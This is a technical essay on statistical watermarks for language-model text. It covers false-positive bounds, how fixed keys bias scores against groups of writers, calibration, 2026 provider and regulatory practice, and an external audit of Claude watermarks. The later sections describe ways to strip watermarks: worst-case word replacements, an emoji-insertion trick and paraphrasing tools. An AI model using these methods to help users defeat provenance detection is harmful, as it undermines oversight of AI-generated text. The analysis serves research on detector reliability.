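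Greater length helps a text reach the threshold only if the text stays free of repeats. With no repeats, an entirely green text first reaches the 1% threshold at about 1,270 tokens, and a text with 80% green tokens at about 3,100. Real prose under a fixed list never reaches it. If the most common token makes up a constant share of the text, the term with C_max grows as fast as the highest possible score. For γ = 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 1%, this term alone exceeds the highest possible score whenever one token makes up more than 0.46% of the text, and in English both "the" and the comma are far more common than that.

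The theorem also gives no false-positive rate for the thresholds that detectors use. With γ = 0.5, its threshold stays above 16 even for α close to 1, so it does not rule out that a detector with a threshold of 4 or 6 flags every text.

Albert's bound is weak mainly because its constants are large. Albert built on an inequality for random permutations that Michel Talagrand proved in 1995, which already contains the factor 16 in the exponent, and accepted larger constants to get a bound of the right general form. Albert's paper also quotes two earlier inequalities, one by Chatterjee (2007) and one by Bercu, Delyon and Rio (2015). The table compares them with other methods for the same example of 200 different tokens.

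| Method | z-score needed for a 1% rate | Green tokens needed out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 3.3 | 44.9 | 418 |
| Bercu, Delyon and Rio | 22.4 | 259 |
| Chatterjee | 7.3 | 152 |
| Hoeffding | 3.03 | 122 |
| Exact binomial test | 2.40 | 117 |
| Normal curve | 2.33 | 117 |

Chatterjee's inequality would already have given a usable threshold, below the average of 159.5 green tokens in the original Maryland experiment.

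### A tighter bound from Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's 1963 inequality gives a much lower threshold and has a short proof. In the earlier notation for repeated pairs, the green count is g = m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + …, where pair i occurs mᵢ times and cᵢ is 1 if the pair is green and 0 if it is red. E is the average over all keys.

1. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives P(g − γT ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λt) · E[e^(λ(g − γT))].
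2. If the pairs have independent colours, this average is a product with one factor for each distinct pair.
3. The contribution of pair i is either 0 or mᵢ. By a lemma of Hoeffding's, its factor is therefore at most e^(λ²mᵢ²/8).
4. The squares of the mᵢ add up to VT, so the whole bound is e^(−λt + λ²VT/8). It is smallest at λ = 4t/(VT), where it equals e^(−2t²/(VT)).
5. A z-score of z corresponds to t = z√(Tγ(1 − γ)). Substituting this gives

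false-positive rate ≤ exp(−2γ(1 − γ)z² / V).

The length of the text cancels out, so it affects the bound only through V. C_max does not appear in the bound. The bound holds for every h, and it also holds for green lists of a fixed size, because the slight negative correlation that a fixed size creates can only lower the average in step 2.

For z = 4, γ = 0.5 and no repeats, the bound is e⁻⁸, or 3.4 in 10,000. That is about ten times the rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave for this threshold, but it holds for every text without repeats, at any length. With γ = 0.25 the bound weakens to e⁻⁶, or 25 in 10,000, because the lemma uses only the range of each term and so allows for the largest variance that range permits, which is the variance at γ = 0.5.

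The next table compares the bound with the true rates at z > 4 for the 200-token texts in which a single pair recurs.

| Occurrences of the pair | V | True rate, γ = 0.5 | Hoeffding bound, γ = 0.5 | True rate, γ = 0.25 | Hoeffding bound, γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0025% | 0.034% | 0.006% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 1.45 | 0.015% | 0.40% | 0.07% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 2.90 | 0.14% | 6.3% | 1.3% | 13% |
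| 40 | 8.80 | 4.5% | 40% | 21% | 51% |

In these examples, the bound is 2 to 45 times the true rate. It has to be loose because it depends only on V and must hold for every pattern of repeats with the same V.

An operator who wants a guaranteed false-positive rate of 3.2 in 100,000 can solve the formula for z. Without repeats, the threshold is 4.55 for γ = 0.5 and 5.26 for γ = 0.25. A text of 200 tokens would then need at least 133 and 83 green tokens, respectively, compared with 129 and 75 under the rule z > 4. Most watermarked texts of that length would still be detected.

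Hoeffding's inequality also gives some support to the threshold of 6 for the fixed list. If "the" occurs 12 times in a text of 200 tokens and nothing else recurs, V is 1.66 and the false-positive rate is at most 0.002%. But repeats of other common words raise V, and at V = 3 the bound weakens to 0.25%.

### The exact test as a theorem

Suppose that, after deduplication, a fixed text has M distinct pairs, each green with probability γ independently of the others. The green count then follows the binomial distribution exactly for every M, so no inequality is needed. A detector that flags the text when its exact p-value is at most α has a false-positive rate of at most α, whatever the text. Wang and Li prove a theorem of the same form for their byte scores.

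The calculation still holds after tokens are discarded, as long as the choice of which to discard does not depend on their colours. *Signature filtering* (Hong, Chen and Yu, 2026) relies on this principle for a detector that deletes certain tokens and repeats the test. Deduplication satisfies the condition because it only looks for repeats. A filter that learns from watermarked outputs is harder to justify, since those outputs contain information about the colours. In an example from the paper, filtering raised the z-score of an unmarked passage from −0.14 to 1.66, still below the threshold.

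Deduplication also need not reduce power. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* shows that, for the Gumbel-max watermark, the detection rule with the best worst-case power discards all repeats whenever such a rule exists.

The theorem requires the hash to give different contexts independent green lists, which *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* justifies by the random choice of the key. Additive hashing can violate this requirement, but a detector that records seeds catches the exceptions. The theorem also requires that the number of distinct pairs not depend on the key. With min hashing it does, but if the number generator behaves ideally, the binomial distribution still holds for the resulting number of pairs, because the generator assigns the colours only after the hash has chosen the seeds.

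The other requirement is that the colours look truly random, and a cryptographic argument supports this. Suppose a pseudorandom function raised some text's false-positive rate by 0.001 over its rate under true randomness. Running the detector on that text would then distinguish the function from true randomness slightly more often than chance. If the function is secure, no efficient test can do this with a noticeable advantage over chance. The argument requires a key that the operator draws at random and keeps secret, so it doesn't cover the public default key in the Maryland group's code.

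If green lists have a fixed size and m different tokens follow the same context, the number of green ones follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* points out that the total over all contexts has no simple formula, since it depends on how often each context occurs.

The binomial test is still conservative with such lists. A hypergeometric count has the same distribution as a sum of independent trials with unequal probabilities. Hoeffding showed in 1956 that such a sum is no more likely than a binomial count with the same mean and number of trials to reach any given value at least one above the mean. Every threshold used in practice is that high, so the binomial p-value remains a valid upper bound for the original scheme.

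### The deduplicated rule for a fixed list

Zhao and colleagues also propose a detector, "Unique", that counts each distinct token once. V and C_max are then both 1, which simplifies the bound in Theorem 3.3. The last term of the paper's corollary has ln(9/α), but the theorem gives 16 ln(9/α). For 200 distinct tokens, the printed formula would lower the threshold from 45 to about 30, which the score still could not reach.

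For practical use they recommend a different rule. If a text contains M distinct tokens and the vocabulary has |V|, the detector should flag it when its z-score exceeds

√(1 − (M − 1)/(|V| − 1)) · Φ⁻¹(1 − α).

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − α) is the usual threshold from the normal curve, which is 4 for a false-positive rate of 3.2 in 100,000. The square root corrects for the fixed size of the green list. A text that used every token in the vocabulary would contain exactly γ|V| green ones under any key, so its score could not vary and the factor is 0. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the threshold falls from 4 to 3.995 for a text with 120 distinct tokens and to 3.79 for one with 5,000.

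This rule relies on the normal approximation, so the theorem does not prove that it works for a text of a given length. A fixed green list would allow an exact test, because the number of green tokens among the distinct tokens would follow a hypergeometric distribution.

According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), researchers including Zhao and colleagues at first checked false-positive rates on only about 500 unmarked texts. An appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper contains a larger check of the deduplicated rule, using 6,200 unmarked texts of various lengths from web pages, answers to questions, encyclopedia articles and TOEFL essays. They scored the texts under several green lists, and the measured false-positive rate agreed well with α over a range of values.

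At a false-positive rate of 1%, testing 6,200 texts against one green list should produce 62 false positives, enough to measure the rate to within about 13% of its value. At the threshold z > 4, where the expected rate is 3.2 in 100,000, it should produce 0.2, so the check provides little evidence about the rate there. Fernandez and colleagues, who could measure much lower rates, found slightly more false positives than expected for h = 0, even after deduplication.

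### When the z-score becomes normal

The limit theorem in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* covers the deduplicated z-score for any h, with the correction for fixed-size lists. Let m_c be the number of different tokens that follow context c in the text. The paper defines an effective length,

M_eff = Σ m_c(|V| − m_c)/(|V| − 1),

where the sum runs over all contexts, and divides the z-score by √(M_eff/M). The theorem requires the largest m_c to become negligible compared with √M_eff as the text grows. Under this condition, the corrected score converges to a standard normal distribution.

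The proof groups the green tokens by context. Different contexts have independent lists, so the groups are independent, and the green count in a group can differ from its mean by at most m_c. If every m_c is small compared with the standard deviation of the total, no group can dominate the sum. This is Lindeberg's condition, under which the central limit theorem holds for independent terms of unequal size.

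According to the paper, the condition is likely to hold in natural text, but this is doubtful with h = 1. If "the" occurs 12 times in a text of 200 tokens, each time before a different word, its m_c is 12, slightly below √M_eff, which is about 14. In a text of 10,000 tokens, "the" might occur 600 times before 300 different words. Its m_c would then be 300, while √M_eff would be at most 100. With a fixed list, all the distinct tokens share one context, so the condition fails at every length.

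The theorem's conditions are stronger than necessary. Since the green count in each group behaves like a sum of independent trials, the total does too. The total therefore approaches a normal distribution whenever its variance grows without limit, even if one context is very common. For a fixed green list, the correction √(M_eff/M) equals the square root in the rule that Zhao and colleagues recommend.

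Like any limit theorem, this one describes what happens as texts grow ever longer and does not bound the error for a particular text. The 25-token example with γ = 0.25 can have a different context for every token and still have a false-positive rate almost seven times the nominal one. The Berry–Esseen theorem does bound the error at each length, but it gives a single bound for all thresholds. For γ = 0.5 and independent colours, it limits the difference between the true and normal probabilities to about 0.47/√T. At 200 tokens this is 0.033, roughly a thousand times the nominal rate of 0.00003. Reducing the bound to that rate would take more than 200 million tokens.

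Rules of thumb about length can also mislead. Hong and colleagues require at least 30 tokens after filtering so that the normal approximation is accurate. For 30 tokens and γ = 0.5, the rule z > 4 has a false-positive rate of 3.0 in 100,000, which is close to the approximation, but with γ = 0.25 the rate is 22 in 100,000.

*Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) also proves that the distribution of the green count becomes normal as the text gets longer. In its plot, the observed scores closely match the normal curve except for minor deviations in the tails, which the paper attributes to the limited length of the texts. But a detector's threshold lies in the tail. Among 1,000 unmarked texts, the highest score would typically be a little above 3, so a plot of that many scores could not show whether the normal curve is accurate at a threshold of 4.

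The limit theorem works better for its original purpose. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* joins up to 1,000 replies into one long text and allows a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, with 100,000 distinct pairs and γ = 0.25, the normal approximation is accurate to within a few percent.

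## One fixed key and many human texts

The exact test with deduplication limits the probability of a false positive for any fixed text if the operator draws the key at random. But an operator draws a key once and then tests thousands of texts with it. A university needs to know what share of its students' essays the detector will flag under the key in use. The theorem limits that share only on average over all the keys the operator might have drawn.

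### A text's rate and a key's rate

The theory bounds a human text's false-positive rate, which is the share of possible keys under which the detector flags that text. Writers instead face a key's false-positive rate, which is the share of human texts that the detector flags under that key.

Let F(x, k) be 1 if the detector flags human text x under key k, and 0 otherwise. Averaging F over all keys gives the false-positive rate of text x, and averaging it over all human texts gives R(k), the false-positive rate of key k. The order of averaging does not matter, so the average of R(k) over all keys equals the average rate over all texts. If no text has a rate above α, the average of R(k) is at most α.

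The false-positive rate of a single key can still be far from α. Suppose there are 100 keys and each human text is flagged under exactly one of them, so a randomly chosen key has a 1% chance of flagging any given text. If that one key differs from text to text, each key may flag about 1% of texts. If it is the same for every text, that key flags all the texts and the other 99 flag none.

By Markov's inequality, at most one key in c can have a false-positive rate of cα or more. For α = 3.2 in 100,000, at most 1 key in 100 flags 0.32% or more of human texts. The theorem gives no stronger bound for a single key without information about how much human texts have in common.

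### How common pairs raise everyone's score

Keys differ in how they score human text because people use many of the same phrases. Under a fixed key, "the" after "of" has the same colour in every document. Deduplication counts the pair only once per document, but it doesn't make the colour vary between documents. A key that happens to colour many common pairs green therefore raises the scores of nearly all writers' texts.

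Suppose that under a certain key, human text is green at a rate of γ(1 + ε) instead of γ. Over T scored tokens, the average surplus is γεT green tokens. Dividing by the standard deviation √(Tγ(1 − γ)) gives the average z-score:

z = ε · √(Tγ/(1 − γ)).

The average score grows with the square root of the length and reaches 4 at

T = 16(1 − γ)/(γε²).

For γ = 0.25 and ε = 0.05, human text is 26.25% green instead of 25%, and the average score reaches 4 at 19,200 tokens. About half of the human texts of that length would then be false positives. This surplus would arise if only 1.7% of the scored tokens belonged to common pairs that are all green and the rest were green at the usual 25% rate.

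For γ = 0.25, the table shows the average score and the share of human texts that score above 4, assuming the scores follow a normal curve with the usual spread.

| Scored tokens | Average z, ε = 0.02 | Texts flagged | Average z, ε = 0.05 | Texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.006% | 0.41 | 0.016% |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.014% | 0.91 | 0.10% |
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 0.07% | 2.04 | 2.5% |
| 20,000 | 1.63 | 0.9% | 4.08 | 53% |

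A detector that counts every occurrence gets the full effect of this growth, because common pairs keep their share of the text however long it gets. With a fixed green list (h = 0), "the" is green under a quarter of all keys, and it may make up 6% of English text. If "the" is green and the usual share of the other tokens is green, ε is 0.18, and the average human text reaches a score of 4 at about 1,500 tokens.

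### How much deduplication helps

Deduplication limits how large the bias can become under most keys, but doesn't remove it. Suppose two human texts have M distinct pairs each, O of which occur in both.

1. Under a random key, the two green counts vary together only through the shared pairs. Their covariance is Oγ(1 − γ).
2. Each count has variance Mγ(1 − γ), so the correlation between the two z-scores is O/M.
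3. If any two texts overlap to about the same extent, each score is the sum of two parts. One is a shift that the key gives to all human texts, with variance O/M. The other is specific to the text and has variance 1 − O/M.

The standard deviation of the common shift is therefore √(O/M), which cannot exceed 1. An average human score of 4 would be at least four standard deviations from the expected value. By Markov's inequality, at most about 1 key in 15,000 can flag half of all human texts of a given length. If the detector uses deduplication, the last row of the table describes an extremely unlucky key, and smaller shifts are much more common.

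The next table applies this to texts of 200 tokens. The overlaps are illustrative assumptions, and the rates come from the normal curve. The table compares a key that causes no common shift with keys whose upward shift is two or three standard deviations. About 1 key in 44 has an upward shift of at least two standard deviations, and about 1 in 740 has one of at least three.

| Texts | Pairs shared, O of M | Standard deviation of the shift | False positives per 100,000, no shift | Shift of two standard deviations | Shift of three standard deviations |
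|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, h = 0 | 30 of 120 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 27 | 190 |
| Prose, h = 1 | 6 of 190 | 0.18 | 2.4 | 11 | 21 |
| Prose, h = 4 | 0 of 196 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Form letters, h = 4 | 98 of 196 | 0.71 | under 0.001 | 13 | 390 |

In every row, the false-positive rate averaged over all keys is the nominal 3.2 per 100,000. Where texts overlap heavily, most keys produce fewer false positives than this, and a few bad keys produce most of the total. An operator cannot tell from the formula whether they have drawn a bad key.

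A narrow context is worst because unrelated texts are more likely to share short sequences. With h = 0, the sequences are single tokens such as "the", "of" and a comma, which every English text contains. With h = 1, two texts may share pairs such as "of the" and "in a". With h = 4, they must share a run of five tokens, which unrelated prose rarely does. The slight excess that Fernandez and colleagues found at h = 0 fits this pattern.

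### Writers who share a topic, dialect or template

A wide context doesn't protect people whose texts resemble each other. Students who write lab reports from the same template share headings and standard sentences, lawyers copy clauses, and programmers copy the opening lines of a file. Writers in one field use the same technical terms, and speakers of one dialect may use constructions that others don't. Each group has its own common pairs, and so its own shift under the key in use.

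Unlike the bias of detectors that assess the prose itself, this bias can't be predicted from a group's writing style, because the colours are random and a new key would change which groups have high scores. But as long as the operator keeps the key, the same people face the higher risk with every document they write. Two flagged reports by one student are also weaker evidence than two independent flags, because the same template may have raised both scores.

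Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) write in *Watermarking* that a provider's own watermark detector avoids some of the biases of general AI detectors, but that a text's length, language and topic can still change the detector's scores.

### Measurements under individual keys

Dao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on green lists. Some of their keys showed an excess on computer code, even at h = 4. The calculation for form letters would predict this, because code from different projects shares long runs of tokens.

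Wang and Li scored their five collections of human text under five keys but pooled the keys in their results. Pooling can hide a bad key, but the average z-scores after deduplication were close to zero, between −0.016 and +0.025 in every collection. With 5,000 to 7,500 scores per collection, chance alone would put these averages within about 0.03 of zero. If the keys had typically shifted all scores by 0.5, as in the example with h = 0, the average over five keys would typically have been about 0.2 from zero. Large shifts in opposite directions could still have cancelled out. The eight-byte context, which is one or two English words, probably helped keep the shifts small.

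An operator can check a key before using it by averaging the z-scores of relatively few human texts. With 1,000 texts, the average has a standard error of only 0.03, so the operator can notice a shift of 0.1 shared by all the texts. Measuring the false-positive rate at z > 4 directly would take millions of texts. If the average is too high, the operator can draw another key. But the check covers only the kinds of text in the sample. A shift that affects only legal forms will hardly change the average of a general web collection, so each group needs its own sample.

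### Setting the threshold from a sample of human text

An operator can also set the threshold using the scores of human texts under the key in use instead of the formula. Researchers often do this in experiments. Wang and Li chose their thresholds so that 1% of 1,000 human texts scored above them, and they recommend the theoretical threshold for operators who have no such sample.

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *DenMark*, use a more careful version for a watermark in the meaning of text spans, which has no green tokens to count. Their method would work equally well for green lists:

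1. Collect n texts without the watermark and score them with the detector. These are the calibration texts.
2. Score the new text.
3. Count the calibration texts that score at least as high as the new text. Call this number r.
4. Compute the p-value (1 + r)/(n + 1) and flag the text if it is at most α.

If the new text is unmarked and comes from the same population as the calibration texts, its score is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 scores, so the chance that it is among the highest α(n + 1) is at most α. The proof requires only that the texts be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so it holds without independent colours, a normal curve or a random key. A key that colours common pairs green raises the calibration scores as well as the new text's score, so the threshold rises too. Long and short texts may score differently, so Ma and colleagues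 compare each text only with calibration texts in the same length range.

#### How the sample size limits the guarantee

With n calibration texts, the smallest p-value this method can give is 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration texts, no text can have a p-value below about 0.1%, however high its score. A false-positive rate of 3.2 in 100,000 requires about 31,600 calibration texts in each length range. An operator can extrapolate beyond the sample with a fitted curve, but the guarantee then depends on the curve being accurate there.

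The guarantee is also an average over the calibration samples that the operator might have collected. For α = 1% and n = 1,000, the rule flags texts that score higher than the tenth-highest calibration text. If scores do not tie, the true false-positive rate of that threshold varies from sample to sample, following a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 991. Its mean is 1.0%, and 95% of samples give a rate between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 10,000 texts, that range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

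#### When the texts change

Calibration fails when the tested texts come from a different population than the calibration texts. Suppose an operator sets the threshold with news articles and then tests reports whose shared wording raises their scores by 0.5. This shift raises the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. At a threshold of 2.33, the rate rises from 1% to 3.4%. At a threshold of 4, it rises from 3.2 to 23 in 100,000, about seven times the intended rate.

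In the scores that Wang and Li measured without deduplication, an operator who had calibrated only on the English web texts would have expected less than a sixth of the false positives that Chinese writers received at a threshold of 3. Deduplication removes most of this difference, so calibration works best on deduplicated scores.

The theorem bounds the false-positive rate for any text, however unusual, but only as an average over keys. Calibration measures the rate for the key in use by averaging over texts, so neither gives a guarantee for a particular writer under a particular key.

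#### Three possible answers

Delbianco and colleagues propose calibrating with two samples, one of unwatermarked texts and one of watermarked texts. Comparing a new text with each sample gives two p-values, and the operator sets a separate limit for each kind of error.

| Compared with unmarked texts | Compared with marked texts | Report |
|---|---|---|
| unusually high score | ordinary score | watermark supported |
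| ordinary score | unusually low score | not supported |
| ordinary score | ordinary score | inconclusive |
| unusually high score | unusually low score | inconclusive |

Short texts often fall in the third row because the two kinds of text have overlapping scores at that length. The fourth row covers anomalies that resemble neither sample. These rows identify weak results that a single threshold would turn into a yes or a no.

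The guarantee again requires exchangeability within each of the two classes. Delbianco and colleagues therefore want providers to state which languages, lengths and kinds of content they have tested, and to recalibrate after release. They also warn that a "not supported" result does not mean a person wrote the text, since an editor may have removed the watermark or the text may have come from another model.

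### Watermarks in use in late 2026

Delbianco and colleagues explain that Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026, though providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marking solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but the law sets no maximum false-positive rate. Companies that sign a voluntary Code of Practice must also watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and test their detectors on texts of different lengths and subjects. They may restrict access to a detector if its results could mislead.

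Anthropic and Google use SynthID-Text instead of green lists. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models with text watermarks in early December 2026. According to Information Age, Google already marks most of its AI-generated text with SynthID. Fixed keys have a similar effect in SynthID-Text. The keys determine zeros and ones for each context-token pair, and the detector averages these values over the text. Unmarked text should average one half, but a phrase that many people use contributes the same values to the score of every text that contains it.

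Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to organisations such as regulators, news media, educational institutions and independent researchers. The company describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive", partly because people use Claude to proofread or translate their own work. It gives no false-positive rate in this explanation or its earlier one.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and an optional version for API customers worldwide. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's test results. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

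That target is more than 300 times the rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave for their threshold. A detector that met it exactly would flag about 100 of 10,000 unmarked essays. OpenAI restricts the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. Rijo describes textGrain as a statistical signal in the model's word choices, which would fit green lists and several other methods.

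### What an outside audit could verify

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested, without a key or a detector, whether Claude's text carries a watermark. Desyatirikov asked the models to write a sentence that contained a given number and ended with one of four fruits. If a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, each number should make certain fruits more likely, however the sentence begins.

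Ten versions of this test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic lists the model as watermarked. Experiments with a small open model pointed to a possible reason, the repeated context masking in SynthID-Text. If the masking also counts contexts in the prompt, a number the model copies from the prompt is already a repeat, and the fruit after it carries no watermark. Desyatirikov therefore showed the number with spaces between its digits and asked the model to write it without them, so that the context was new.

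In September, the redesigned test found a large effect in Fable 5.1. The share of the most frequent fruit varied by 57 percentage points between numbers, compared with 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had not yet listed as marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some numbers more often than others. Under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, these refusals made the result inconclusive. An open model without a watermark varied by 59 points in the same kind of test, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of a watermark.

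Anthropic later listed the other two models as marked, and Desyatirikov repeated the test on 8 November. Sonnet 5 now varied by 47 points, and its pattern closely resembled Fable's. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost nothing. The change in Sonnet 5 is the best evidence in the audit for a watermark, because the model's name and the prompts had stayed the same. Two newer models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, had similar patterns, as one would expect if Anthropic uses the same keys for several models. An unlucky set of keys would then affect people whose texts a detector checks for any of those models.

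The audit could not test the false-positive rate, since that requires running the detector on human text. Someone with access to Anthropic's preview could run it on texts written before language models were in common use. If the true rate is 1%, 10,000 such texts would be enough to estimate the overall rate to within about a tenth of its value and to compare a few large groups of writers.

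## Edited, paraphrased and mixed text

Most published detection rates are for text that comes straight from the model. In practice, people shorten it, reword it, run it through another program or paste parts of it into their own writing. These changes can weaken the watermark until the detector misses it. A detector might also unfairly flag a person whose own writing has passed through an editor, a grammar checker or a chatbot.

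### What one edit does to the count

Suppose a watermarked text with h = 1 contains "The weather today was cold and grey", and someone replaces "cold" with "chilly". The detector looks up "chilly" in the list that "was" produces, so the colour at that position may change. The next token is still "and", but its list now comes from "chilly", so its colour may change too. "Grey" still follows "and" and keeps its colour.

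Replacing one token therefore affects two pairs when h = 1, and h + 1 pairs when the hash uses all h preceding tokens. With skip hashing, it affects two pairs at any width. With min hashing at h = 4, the new token has a two in five chance of changing the seed at each of the next four positions, so it affects 2.6 pairs on average, including its own.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues worked through an example for the hard watermark with γ = 0.5. A text of 1,000 tokens is entirely green and scores 31.6. An attacker who knows the lists replaces 200 tokens, each time choosing a red word that also makes the next token red. This removes 400 green tokens and leaves 600, so the score is

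z = (600 − 500) / √250 = 6.3.

The detector still flags the text easily. The attacker would need 219 such replacements to bring the score below 4, and for very long texts the number approaches a quarter of all tokens. An attacker who doesn't know the lists removes half as many green tokens per replacement, because a token whose colour is redrawn comes out green half the time. After 200 such replacements, the text has about 800 green tokens and scores about 19.

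Text with the soft watermark starts with fewer green tokens, so fewer replacements can prevent detection. If 800 of 1,000 tokens are green, which is close to the average share in the original experiments, 119 worst-case replacements are enough.

For edits made without knowledge of the lists, there is a simple rule. If someone replaces a random share r of the tokens, a pair survives only if all h + 1 of its tokens do. The average surplus of green tokens, and with it the average z-score, shrinks by a factor of

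(1 − r)^(h+1).

Reordering words also breaks pairs, even if every word stays. Zhao and colleagues swapped words at random in watermarked answers and measured the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random marked text above a random unmarked one. With the original scheme, the AUC fell from 0.88 at a swap rate of 10% to 0.70 at 50%. With their fixed green list, where order doesn't matter, the AUC stayed at about 0.97.

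### The edit-distance theorem

Zhao and colleagues also proved how far any set of edits can lower the score. They measure the amount of editing by the edit distance η, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. For a text of T tokens with score z before editing and z′ afterwards, their theorem for the original scheme with h = 1 reads

z′ ≥ z − max{ (2 + γ/2)η / √T, (2 − γ/2)η / √(T − η) }.

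The 2 comes from the two pairs that an edit can destroy, and the terms with γ/2 allow for changes in length. In the 2023 example, T = 1,000, η = 200, γ = 0.5 and z = 31.6. The larger of the two terms is then 14.2, so the score after editing should be at least 17.4. But the worst-case edits in the example bring it down to 6.3, so the theorem can't be right as printed.

The proof shows where the error arises. It works with the quantity (g − γT)/√T and then treats it as the z-score, which also has √(γ(1 − γ)) in the denominator. The correct bound is

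z′ ≥ z − max{ (2 + γ/2)η / √T, (2 − γ/2)η / √(T − η) } / √(γ(1 − γ)).

Including the missing factor doubles the possible loss for γ = 0.5 and multiplies it by 2.3 for γ = 0.25. In the example, the corrected bound guarantees a score of at least 3.2, which is consistent with the actual score of 6.3. The version published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has the same formula as the preprint and also omits the factor.

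If the edits are all replacements, the length stays the same and the bound becomes simpler:

z′ ≥ z − (h + 1)η / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

This gives exactly 6.3 in the example, so no better guarantee is possible for replacements. The theorem for the fixed list omits the same factor, but the paper's main comparison still holds after the correction. A replacement can remove at most one green token under a fixed list and up to two with h = 1, so the fixed list withstands twice as many replacements.

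The error matters for texts of ordinary length. For example, a 200-token text with γ = 0.5 might contain 160 green tokens. Detection requires 129, so the text can lose 31 and still be detected. With h = 1, detection is therefore guaranteed after any 15 replacements. The printed formula gives 28 edits, but 16 well-chosen replacements are enough to bring the score below 4. The guarantee covers 31 replacements with a fixed list, and only 6 with h = 4 and additive hashing.

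Edit distance is also a poor measure of effort. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrasing program can make many edits while keeping the meaning. They also describe a trick that needs no rewriting. A user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. This takes one edit per word, but a text editor can make them all with one command. With h = 1, the model chose each word from the green list set by the preceding emoji, but the detector now uses the list set by the preceding word. The words' new colours are unrelated to the model's choices, so the average score is zero. A fixed green list still works because a word's colour doesn't depend on what precedes it.

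### Detection after paraphrasing

Researchers have measured how often ordinary rewriting defeats the detector, because a worst-case theorem doesn't give that rate. In 2023 Zhao and colleagues tested 200-token texts from LLaMA-7B, watermarked with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. They used ChatGPT and DIPPER, a model trained to paraphrase, to reword the texts, and BART to summarize them. DIPPER ran at two settings, the second with more varied wording. They set the detection thresholds so that 1% or 10% of unmarked texts scored above them.

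The table gives the percentage of watermarked texts that the detector identified. The first number in each cell is for continuations of Wikipedia passages, and the second is for long answers to questions.

| Paraphraser | Original scheme, 1% false positives | Original scheme, 10% | Fixed list, 1% | Fixed list, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| ChatGPT | 56.5 / 32.7 | 85.3 / 67.3 | 86.6 / 44.2 | 96.1 / 86.5 |
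| DIPPER, first setting | 38.6 / 37.2 | 73.8 / 74.0 | 72.9 / 63.9 | 92.2 / 90.9 |
| DIPPER, second setting | 49.0 / 43.2 | 81.0 / 84.5 | 77.7 / 69.3 | 94.1 / 94.8 |
| BART | 34.2 / 45.7 | 66.7 / 78.3 | 59.0 / 65.6 | 86.1 / 88.5 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, paraphrasing made the original scheme miss between 43% and 67% of the texts it had caught before. The fixed list did better in every comparison. Oddly, the DIPPER setting with more varied wording removed less of the watermark than the other setting. The thresholds are also imprecise, since 1% of about 500 unmarked texts is only five.

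The table has no figures for the much stricter threshold of z > 4, but the two measured rates allow a rough estimate. If the scores of paraphrased texts follow a normal curve, and the thresholds for 1% and 10% false positives were near the theoretical 2.33 and 1.28, the original scheme would detect only about 2% to 10% of these texts at z > 4. A detector strict enough for accusations would therefore miss nearly all paraphrased texts of 200 tokens.

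Fernandez and colleagues measured the corrected test's power at a strict false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. As a stand-in for synonym substitution, they gave each token a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one. Their results for γ = 0.25 appear below, next to the share of the green surplus that the rule above predicts will survive.

| Context width | Surplus that survives | Caught before and after, δ = 2 | δ = 3 | δ = 4 |
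|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 70% | 16% → 2% | 58% → 20% | 70% → 39% |
| h = 1 | 49% | 41% → 5% | 77% → 30% | 88% → 58% |
| h = 4 | 17% | 44% → 0% | 76% → 3% | 88% → 14% |

The collapse at h = 4 fits the prediction. The fixed list (h = 0) keeps the largest share of its surplus, but the detector caught fewer texts with it than with h = 1, both before and after the replacements, probably because deduplication leaves fewer tokens to score. At the suggested default of δ = 2, no context width gave useful detection after the replacements.

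These results are all from 2023 and use models that are now old. Wong, Zhou and colleagues' *An End-to-End Model for Logits-Based Large Language Models Watermarking* (2025) tested the original scheme on 200-token texts from three models, including Qwen2.5-7B. The paper reported F1 scores of 1.00 for unedited text, 0.97 to 0.99 after synonym substitution, and 0.83 to 0.88 after paraphrasing. F1 combines the share of marked texts caught with the share of flags that are correct.

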